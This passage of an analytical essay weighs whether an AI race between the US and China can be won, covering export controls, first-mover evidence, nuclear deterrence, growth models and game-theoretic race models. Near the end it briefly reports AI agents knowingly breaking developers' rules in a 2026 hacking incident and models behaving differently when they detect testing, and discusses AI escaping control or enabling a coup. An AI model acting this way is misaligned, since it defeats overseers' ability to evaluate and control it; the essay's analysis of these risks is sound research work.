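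The paper explains how Chinese developers have stayed close despite this. They smuggle chips, and prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. They also rent banned chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is possible because American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Finally, they distil American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028, which differ in whether the US government closes these loopholes.

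If the government acts, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing. China matches that year's best models only in 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI and have more leverage in negotiations with Beijing. If the government does nothing, or loosens the controls, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then makes up for the gap by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and by selling cheap models and data centres abroad.

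Anthropic would gain commercially from rules that hold back its Chinese competitors, so its forecast deserves some suspicion. A lead of 12 to 24 months would also be unusual, since the longest gap Epoch recorded up to 2025 was 14 months. The slowdown Reuters reported in November matches what Anthropic predicted tighter controls would cause. But it is recent, and the chip limits and the measures against distillation came at about the same time, so nobody can yet tell which mattered more.

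One objection is that a shortage of chips pushes Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently. There is some evidence of this, since CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Anthropic replies that finding more efficient algorithms takes compute, so the side with more chips will find more of them.

Even if Anthropic is right about all this, its paper does not support premise 2 as it stands. The paper describes a lead that lasts only if governments keep defending it, and it rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has "conclusively" won.

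### Whether racing ahead speeds up the rival

Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that a leader who accelerates tends to pull competitors along. Their main example is o1, which gave Chinese developers a proven target and shifted the competition from chips, where they were weak, to algorithms, where they could develop their own.

Hurrying lengthens the leader's lead only to the extent that the follower does not copy the leader. Suppose the leader would reach some level of AI in 36 months and the follower in 44, but the leader hurries and gets there in 24. If the follower depends on its own work, it still arrives in month 44, and the lead grows from eight months to 20. If the follower gets most of its progress by copying, it arrives in month 32. The lead is then still eight months, and everyone has had a year less to make the technology safe.

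The record since 2023 looks more like the first case. The frontier has moved much faster since reasoning models appeared, but Chinese developers did not fall far behind. Kimi K3's lag in July 2026 was below the average for 2023 to 2025. The autumn's figures may be the start of a different pattern.

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI spreads through papers, online access to models and the hiring of researchers, but they acknowledge that some technologies spread slowly. The leaders in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography have kept their advantage for decades because it depends on factories, capital and skills that engineers learn only by practice. Extreme ultraviolet lithography is used to make the best AI chips, so AI's most important input may stay with the leaders even as ideas about AI spread.

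On this point the essay is closer to Anthropic's paper than its title suggests. Arbel and Tokson think policymakers may be right to seek a sustainable lead through chip design, lithography, data centres and power generation. None of these requires a company to release a model before it finishes testing. An advantage in chips is a reason for export controls and power stations, but only a weak reason to cut precautions.

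### First movers in ordinary markets

Economists and marketing researchers have studied for decades whether pioneers keep their customers. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) identified three sources of advantage. A pioneer may have better technology, through experience or patents. It may secure scarce assets, such as raw materials or the best locations, before others arrive. And its customers may find it expensive or difficult to switch to another supplier.

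They also listed reasons why it can be better to come later. Followers can copy an invention for less than the pioneer spent developing it. They can wait until it is clear what works and what customers want. When the technology changes, the pioneer may keep using the old one because of its large investment.

The technological advantage is weak in AI, for the reasons already given. Scarce assets matter more, since a company that has reserved chips and electricity for years ahead leaves less for others. Customers can switch easily for now. Arbel and Tokson observe that AI products have few network effects, meaning that a chatbot, unlike a telephone, does not become much more useful to one person because others use it too. But customers may find it harder to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits and manages their email and payments.

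Early research seemed to show that pioneers usually did well. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that this was because researchers had questioned surviving companies, many of which wrongly described themselves as pioneers. They instead used newspapers, magazines and other records from the time to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47% of the true pioneers had failed. The average pioneer had 10% of the market, and pioneers still led in only 11% of the categories. Companies that became leaders early in a market's growth had entered 13 years after the pioneer on average but did far better.

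Most of these were consumer products, such as disposable nappies and video recorders, and 13 years is longer than commercial chatbots have existed. The study is good evidence against the claim that pioneers in general keep their markets, but weaker evidence about a technology that may help to improve itself.

In the AI industry, Anthropic started behind OpenAI and has since passed it in reported quarterly revenue. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion, well under half of OpenAI's. A year later, Anthropic's was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), and OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

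Part of the difference comes from accounting, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI does not. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion by its own method and $70 billion by Anthropic's. If the same ratio held for the quarter, OpenAI's revenue by that method would have been about $14 billion, which is still less than Anthropic's.

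Losing first place has not been fatal to OpenAI so far. Its revenue almost tripled in the year Anthropic overtook it. But its adjusted operating loss for the quarter, $10.9 billion, was larger than its sales, and it can sustain losses on that scale only while investors are willing to fund them.

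## Does a lead in AI become power that no one can resist?

OpenAI survived losing first place partly because Anthropic, though ahead, had no power over it. According to premise 3, a large enough lead in AI would give the leader power over everyone. If so, even a lead of a year or two could be enough, provided the leader used it before the others caught up.

Bostrom calls power that no one can resist a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defines as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient" for a project "to achieve complete world domination". The definition describes an ability, so a leader could have the advantage and never use it. A country that could win any naval battle or ruin its rivals' trade would still lack the advantage if one of those rivals could refuse its most important demands.

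*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue adversaries in many places but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have nothing to fear from its rivals and could treat them as it liked. Only a strategic monopoly meets Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

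### Whether gradual progress could be enough

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even a gradual transition to superintelligence could give one project such an advantage. He used "soft takeoff" to mean that AI would change the world roughly as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster.

The argument is that for much of human history, a 30-year lead in technology was probably too small to let one group conquer everyone else. During and after the Industrial Revolution it was probably enough, because technology changed so much in 30 years. If the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, three years would be enough at 10 times the pace, and about four months at 100 times. Leads of that length are fairly common today, and Kokotajlo thought a company could keep one for a few years by guarding its ideas.

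Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival discovers ten a year, the lead is three years. If the rival becomes ten times faster, it finds the same 30 ideas in less than four months, and the leader needs 300 secret ideas to be three years ahead.

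A leader that makes all its own discoveries and keeps them secret can build up a stock of ideas its rival lacks as its research accelerates. But if nine-tenths of its new ideas are public, that secret stock grows only slightly while the rival works through it faster and faster, so the lead in time shrinks sharply.

Kokotajlo still believes faster progress shortens the lead a conqueror would need. He also thinks a single company with 30% of the strategically important research at the start of the transition could probably gain a decisive advantage. He pictures that company taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than fighting it.

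When a reader asked whether domination might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, he answered "Maybe". If it does, domination depends on the capability lead, but nobody has measured how large that lead must be. The 30-year figure is also a guess, based on history.

### Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers squeezing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate how much a technological lead can matter. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had better sensors, guided bombs and early stealth aircraft, a lead he puts at 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more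 than 3,000 tanks.

If a century of progress takes ten years, a lead of two or three years equals 20 or 30 years at the old pace. Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of "a year or two or three" could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage in the Gulf War, and that a few months might be as decisive after a rapid intelligence explosion.

But the coalition's lead was in equipment that its troops already had and knew how to use. The F-117 stealth aircraft first flew ten years before the war. The political scientist James Fearon stresses this delay between developing a technology and using it in war in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND. An AI might have a brilliant idea for a swarm of drones, but people must still build the factories, get production working,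 and settle thousands of questions about how the armed forces will use the drones. The people who settle those questions work in different organisations and want different things.

A two-year lead in AI research therefore gives a shorter military lead, or none if the rival manufactures faster. Aschenbrenner replies that robots will build the factories. He thinks the leading country's economy could grow by tens of percent a year and leave the others far behind "within at most a decade". That may be right, but a decade is much longer than the lead he calls decisive. An economy growing 50% a year would be only 2.25 times its original size after two years.

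It is also unclear whether better weapons would favour attackers. Fearon guesses that once several states have advanced AI, it will help defenders more, because attackers have to cross open ground, where improved sensors and targeting can find them. He does expect the first country to use AI well in battle to gain some advantage. Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones, and China might use AI to target American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Such gains can mean serious losses for the other side, but they amount to subnuclear dominance at most.

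### Finding every submarine

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike. As long as a rival has it, a first strike would be suicidal, as the former White House official Nikita Lalwani explained in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy the rival's weapons before they are launched, cut off the orders to launch them, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

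Land-based silos don't move, so the weapons that make retaliation certain are mainly those on submarines and trucks, which survive because an attacker doesn't know where they are. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warned that new sensors and data analysis might expose both. A single underwater sensor picks up a faint, ambiguous signal, but an AI system that combined signals from thousands of sensors might be able to track a submarine. This would create the "transparent ocean" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Aschenbrenner suggests that millions of mouse-sized drones could also slip across the border to find and sabotage the weapons.

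Physics limits what an AI can detect. Goldstein and Salib point out in Lawfare that seawater carries only so much usable information about engine noise. Greater intelligence cannot recover information that never reaches the sensor. The defender can also respond. Fearon mentions decoys, bombers that stay in the air, and launchers that move at random, which an AI cannot predict because it has no way of getting the information it would need. A colleague suggested to him that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

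The attacker has to succeed against almost every weapon at once, because each one that survives may destroy a city. Suppose the rival has 100 hidden launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To raise that to 90%, the attacker needs a 99.9% chance of destroying each one.

No attacker could know that its success rate was that high, because no one can rehearse the destruction of another country's arsenal. Fearon doubts that even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the probability of an event that needs thousands of untested steps to go right. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is less sceptical about the technology but reaches much the same conclusion. It argues that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible,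 but not certain enough to justify the risk.

Missile defence has the same difficulty. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, "99%" of which the defenders intercepted. If the other three had carried nuclear warheads, the result would have been a catastrophe. He argues that the leader could use automated factories to build thousands of interceptors for every missile, but the rival could still send its bombs some other way. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon asks why smugglers who can get large amounts of drugs into a country couldn't also bring in small nuclear devices.

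Attacks on the command system look easier, but cutting a rival's communications disables its weapons only for a while, so the attacker would then have to use bombs or overthrow the government. The defender can also keep its most important systems off any network and use printed tables of random codes.

Fearon's case is strongest when the rival has a large, well-hidden arsenal and time to adapt. It is weaker when the arsenal is small or badly protected, or when the rival learns of the danger too late. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could make a successful attack on a rival's arsenal feasible by the mid-2030s. The LessWrong post considers how an attacker might avoid a single dramatic strike, either by weakening its rival in steps that are each too small to justify nuclear war or by using AI to persuade the rival's leaders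 not to retaliate.

Much therefore depends on what we assume a superintelligence could do. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that can control the minds of generals and presidents. But he argues that if AI could do anything that physics permits, nobody could safely trust even their own government with it, so the sensible policy would be to stop everyone from building it rather than to hurry.

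While deterrence holds, being much stronger than a rival gives a country less power over it than one might expect. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous, and America's enormous superiority hasn't persuaded it to give them up. Fearon writes that a conflict between great powers used to resemble a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won, but that nuclear weapons made it more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side may win if it cares more about the outcome.

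Also from RAND, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) uses similar reasoning to argue that the United States should put less effort into reaching AGI first and more into making itself hard to defeat, whoever gets there. To do so, it would need a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces as they develop. Officials may find this hard to accept. In RAND exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who believed that AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

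### What two companies found in the world's cryptography

A lead in hacking could turn into power quickly because hacking needs no new factories. Fearon concedes that an AI that could fix all of its owner's security flaws and disable the enemy's command systems at the same time could make a conventional attack much more effective, at least for a short time.

In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, so a government that alone knew of a serious weakness might read its rivals' messages or send them false ones. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported attacks on a signature scheme called HAWK and on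 a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, but neither attack affected systems in use.

The two companies found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that one developer would struggle to keep such a discovery to itself. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so any developer's model may find them once it is capable enough. But neither company has said exactly when it made its discovery, and one may have known for weeks or months before the other. Both companies are also American and similarly capable, so their discoveries are weak evidence of how soon a Chinese developer would find the same weaknesses.

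The companies told the US government, and on 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards that rest on different mathematics and do not have the same weaknesses. Officials saw no immediate threat (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Agencies in Britain and Australia and eight technology companies joined the call (Kovacs 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

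A government that wanted to exploit such a discovery would have needed to protect its own systems in case the rival made the same discovery, but a public rush to new standards would have alerted the rival that there was something to find. The United States chose to warn people. Had it kept quiet, it might have had a useful period of spying, since even Anthropic and OpenAI, which are hurrying, expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems to new standards. That would have been a great advantage in intelligence, but it would not have removed China's nuclear weapons, which are not connected to any network if they resemble the American ones that Goldstein and Salib describe.

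### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also come to dominate the world without attacking anyone, because its economy became much larger than all the others. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

Economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep their relative size, and so would two developers' AI if it grew at the same rate. Davidson thinks AI and robots could break this pattern. Today an economy cannot manufacture more workers, but one that ran on AI and robots could. More output would buy more labour, which would produce more output, so growth would keep accelerating.

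He models this with a growth rate that is proportional to the size of the economy:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k sets the pace. This is the same faster-than-exponential growth that b = 1 gave for AI capability, and it has the same effect on a lead. Suppose a bloc of countries starts with 60% of world output and neither trades with the others nor lets them copy its technology. Its share rises to 67% when its own output has doubled, 86% when it has grown tenfold and 98% when it has grown a hundredfold.

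The United States has about 25% of world output. If all other countries traded freely with each other, they would form a bloc with 75%, and by the same equation the bloc would outgrow the United States. By the time the bloc had grown tenfold, the American share would have fallen below 5%. A country or alliance has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

Davidson finds it plausible that a lead in AI could become power that no one can resist. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable gain from AI would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. Cutting off trade would hurt, because no country can make advanced chips alone. But if every country's output fell by two-thirds, the leader's share would stay the same, and an economy that doubled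 every year would soon recover the loss.

Davidson is most troubled by the possibility that other countries would copy the technology. American AI would be most valuable where it could direct workers and machines, most of which are outside the United States. He imagines American AI telling workers in a German factory how to build better robots, which would stay in Germany and build more robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid American companies from making some of their most profitable sales. He therefore concludes that one country could outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. An alliance that extended today's export controls on chips, or a small group that had seized power, might attempt this.

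In a reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on LessWrong, a reader objects that secrets will be much easier to keep once AI systems have replaced human researchers, since there will be nobody to bribe or hire away. That would help a leader guard its algorithms, but it would do less to protect the design of a robot, which a buyer can take apart to see how it works.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. He supposes that it has a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machines and factories, compared with roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. The company would need about nine doublings to overtake everyone else. If its monopoly lasted another nine months, its machines and factories would have to double every month. Davidson estimated that each doubling would take about a year just after AGI, though he has since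 become more open to a faster pace. A government would also have strong reasons to intervene long before the company overtook everyone else.

The scenario requires growth that, as Davidson acknowledges, most economists do not expect. It also leaves out military force. If Fearon is right, a country with 90% of the world's output still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed country with 2%. But it could buy far more sensors and interceptors than its rival could buy missiles. After some decades of such spending, Fearon's confidence in deterrence would be harder to accept.

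### Invention and use

The economic argument also assumes that the country with the best AI gets the most growth from it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues instead that the countries that rose in earlier industrial revolutions were those that spread a general-purpose technology most widely through their economies, whether or not they had invented it.

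In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding credits American firms, which adopted machine tools across many industries, and American schools, which trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers to work with them. A century later Japan had overtaken the United States in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips, and many people expected it to become the leading economy. It did not, and Ding attributes this to the wider spread of computing in American business.

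If AI follows this pattern, a six-month lead at the frontier matters little compared with the skills of average engineers. The best reason to doubt that it will is that AI may spread faster. The technologies Ding studied took decades to spread, partly because people had to learn how to use them. An AI that can redesign a factory and instruct its staff would remove some of that delay, but someone would still have to buy machines, get permits and persuade managers. Such an AI may also speed up adoption in the follower's country as much as in the leader's, as in Davidson's German example.

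### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest precedent for a strategic monopoly is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. It used two of them against Japan, which surrendered within days. Over the next four years, it also had the world's largest economy, while its main rival, the Soviet Union, was recovering from a devastating war. The United States still did not come to dominate the world, which suggests that a temporary monopoly on a superior weapon is not enough to do so.

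The Soviet Union nevertheless tightened its hold on eastern Europe. It rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, supported the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States moved bombers to Britain but broke the blockade with cargo planes. The American nuclear monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack on western Europe, though nobody can be sure that Stalin intended one.

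The bomb brought the United States so little obedience partly because the country had few bombs, about nine in 1946 and roughly 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a US military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the country surrender. Soviet troops could meanwhile have overrun much of Europe.

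The other reason was that American leaders were unwilling to start such a war, though some people wanted them to. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise. The chance passed sooner than Washington expected. The Central Intelligence Agency thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in 1953, but the Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested one in August 1949.

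This history counts against the idea that a short monopoly automatically becomes domination, but an atomic bomb could not design a better bomb or build the aircraft to carry it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up every later military invention, and suggest that its sole owner might overwhelm other countries as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. At the pace Aschenbrenner expects, a country that alone had superintelligence for four years, about as long as the American nuclear monopoly lasted, would make 40 years of ordinary military progress.

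In another respect, an AI leader would have a harder task than the United States did when it alone had atomic bombs. Before August 1949, the Soviet Union could not answer an atomic attack with one of its own, whereas Russia and China now can. American planners also knew how many bombs they had and roughly what each would do. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often badly wrong, so a government might be unable to tell whether its lead was decisive without risking a nuclear war.

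## Does winning help if the AI escapes control or the rival attacks first?

Even if a government were certain that its AI was about to give it a decisive strategic advantage, it would still have to finish the AI before a frightened rival attacked, and then keep the AI under control. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the beliefs that make a race look necessary also imply that it is extremely dangerous.

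For the sake of argument, they accept two of these beliefs: that the first state to build superintelligence could defeat all the others, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival. They expect that in a race between such governments, rivals would have reason to attack the leader. They also think the leader might lose control of its AI, and that even if it kept control, a few people in the winning country could seize power there.

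### Why a rival might attack

If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China and Russia would have reason to stop an American project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman think China or Russia might try a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using hacking, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. The attacker would be betting that the United States would not reply with all-out nuclear war.

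Rivals who did not realise what superintelligence could do would not attack the leader, but they would not be racing to build it either, so the leader would have no need to hurry. If the leader tried to hide the project, rivals could still look for signs of it in electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Rivals might also hold back because they still expected to win, but then the race would be very close and the leader would not have months to spare for safety. Good security would give rivals more reason to attack, because they could not steal the leader's work.

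This reasoning works for the governments Katzke and Futerman describe, but real governments may take AI seriously enough to race without being willing to start a war over it. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains a theory. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be much more likely if one side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war.

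Even if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, a government that doubted this might strike first in a crisis.

### Controlling an AI that could defeat any army

An AI that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat the army of the country that built it, so if it escaped control, the winner would be as helpless as the losers. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but anyone who believes that such an AI would give its builder a decisive advantage has to accept how bad losing control of it would be.

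They also argue that the belief implies a higher chance of losing control. If AI improved slowly, rivals would have time to catch up or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires very fast progress. Developers would then have little time to check that the methods that controlled one generation of AI also worked on a much stronger one. This part of the argument needs more support, because a country might gain a decisive advantage more slowly by outgrowing the rest of the world economically, as Davidson imagines. Rapidly improving AI might also speed up alignment research.

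Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a "healthy lead" could use part of it for extra work on alignment during the intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that China would not attack in the meantime and that the US government would want to use its lead this way. They note that the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about alignment. A leader that is six months ahead can spend at most six months on safety before its rivals catch up, and if it cannot see their unreleased models, it won't know whether it has six months or two.

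Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Today's systems sometimes knowingly break their developers' rules, as AI agents did in a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. They can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently when they can. A developer in a hurry could therefore get good test results and still not know how its AI would behave in use.

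### Who controls the winner's AI

Even if the leader avoids a war and keeps its AI under control, that control will belong to a company, the head of a project or part of the security services. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Preventing a coup would require the AI to refuse unlawful orders from its operators, as soldiers should. A race leaves little time to work out such rules, and secrecy keeps the public from having a say in them.

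A leader planning a coup would not need the consent of soldiers and officials if an AI could do their work. The American nuclear monopoly did not turn any president into a dictator, but an atomic bomb is of little use in a coup. The danger from such an AI depends on a country's laws and on who runs the project, so it does not follow from the two assumptions alone. Anyone who wants to win in order to protect democracy still has to take it into account.

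Katzke and Futerman describe war, loss of control and concentrated power as successive barriers to a victory worth having. Even a country that was sure to win the race would have only about a 51% chance of getting past all three if its chance of getting past each one were 80% (an invented figure).

Racing could still be the better choice if holding back were riskier. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence it builds. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds, because building carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% risk. It would do better to hold back if it could reduce the chance of China building one to below 10%.

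### When rushing is the best reply

Whether racing defeats its own purpose therefore depends on how the rival responds. In a model with two competitors, each decides whether to be careful or to rush. Each values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and the rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a competitor does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks the rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

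The remaining numbers are invented:

- Two careful competitors each win half the time, and the winner's AI is safe 90% of the time.
- A competitor that rushes alone wins 80% of the time, but its AI is safe only 60% of the time. If the careful one wins, its AI is still 90% safe.
- If both rush, each wins half the time and the winner's AI is safe 60% of the time.

At an enmity level of e = 1, a competitor gains only from its own safe victory. Two careful competitors each get 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If only one rushes, it gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the careful one gets 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If both rush, each gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. At lower levels of enmity, each also gains from the rival's safe victories, which is the second term in the table's sums.

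| Own choice | Rival's choice | Sum | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Care | 0.45 + 0.45(1 − e) | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.81 |
| Rush | Care | 0.48 + 0.18(1 − e) | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.624 |
| Care | Rush | 0.18 + 0.48(1 − e) | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.564 |
| Rush | Rush | 0.30 + 0.30(1 − e) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

At e = 1, a developer does better by rushing, whether its rival is careful (0.48 rather than 0.45) or rushes too (0.30 rather than 0.18). Both therefore rush and get 0.30 each, although they would each have got 0.45 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess they serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

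At e = 0.5, each side does best by copying the other. Care is better if the rival is careful (0.675 versus 0.57), and rushing is better if the rival rushes (0.45 versus 0.42). This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, so a hunter who expects the others to chase hares will chase one too. Both sides prefer the careful outcome, but each needs some confidence that the other will be careful. In this example, a chance above 22% that the rival is careful is enough to make care the better choice.

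At e = 0.2, care is best either way. On these numbers, the game is a stag hunt for any enmity between 0.33 and 0.89, and a prisoner's dilemma only above that. The boundaries move if rushing is less dangerous. If an AI built in a rush were safe 70% of the time, the prisoner's dilemma would begin at about 0.59. (In more detailed models, competitors choose how much safety to give up instead of simply rushing or not.)

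Katzke and Futerman think states actually face a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma", even though they assume that governments see a rival's victory as the worst possible outcome. This is compatible with the column for e = 1 because the choices are different. In the table, both competitors build the AI and one of them wins, whereas states that cooperate in *The Manhattan Trap* don't build superintelligence at all, so nobody falls under a rival's power. A government that only wants to be secure would prefer this to a 90% chance of winning safely.

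Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on governments having defensive aims, since a government that wants to dominate might not stop, and on each being able to check that the other has stopped. They think checking is feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and would look different from civilian AI. The point about data centres is still strong, but the companies now trying to build superintelligence are using the same general-purpose models that they sell to customers, so their projects may be hard to distinguish from civilian AI.

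### Releasing an AI that both sides think is unsafe

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which each side may release AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so. The side that releases it first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and the leader gets a prize V. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each side D. If the winner takes the whole prize, the two sides can expect:

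Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

Going first is better by πV − I. The disaster doesn't affect this difference because it hits both sides equally, which Tan calls the "cancellation effect". Each side wants to go first whenever V is above I/π, however bad the disaster would be. But releasing the AI is worth the risk in itself only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

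Suppose the AI is safe half the time, the prize is 60, the cost is 5 and each side loses 100 in a disaster. The leader can expect 30 − 50 − 5 = −25, and the follower −50. Both would be better off if nobody released the AI, but each would rather lead than follow. If the disaster were twice as bad, the leader could expect −75 and the follower −100, so going first would still be better by 25. The suicide region would grow from prizes between 10 and 110 to those between 10 and 210.

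In a nuclear standoff, both sides survive if neither launches a first strike, so the worse a nuclear war would be, the more reason each has to wait. But waiting gives no protection in Tan's race, because the other side goes ahead anyway.

The conclusion depends mainly on that last assumption. If both sides wait, nobody releases the AI and both get 0. With the numbers above, waiting becomes the better choice once the chance that the rival will also wait is above 50%. If the disaster means a loss of 200, the threshold falls to 25%. So when the rival might wait, a worse disaster is a reason for caution. Inside the suicide region, a government that is sure its rival will wait always prefers to wait too, as in a stag hunt.

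Tan contrasts the model with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose before the race begins. In the RAND model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first. The two models differ mainly on whether either side can still affect what the other does, which is an empirical question about governments.

Tan's model becomes more worrying when each side thinks it is the more careful one. The harm from a disaster then no longer cancels out, because going first seems to make the disaster less likely. If a developer believes its own AI would be safe 60% of the time and its rival's only 40%, a disaster that does 100 units of harm adds 20 to the apparent benefit of going first, and one that does 200 adds 40. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". Both sides can believe their own AI is safer, but at most one of them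 can be right. Because the premium grows with the harm each side expects, an accident that made everyone more afraid of AI could speed up the race.

Tan suggests that regulators make a developer pay a large deposit, which it loses if it releases an AI without an independent safety certificate. To remove the problem completely, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to each side, which Tan admits nobody could pay. Another remedy is to share the prize. In the example above, the loser would have to receive about 48% of it. But a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise to share, since by definition no one could force it to pay.

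### Deterrence by sabotage

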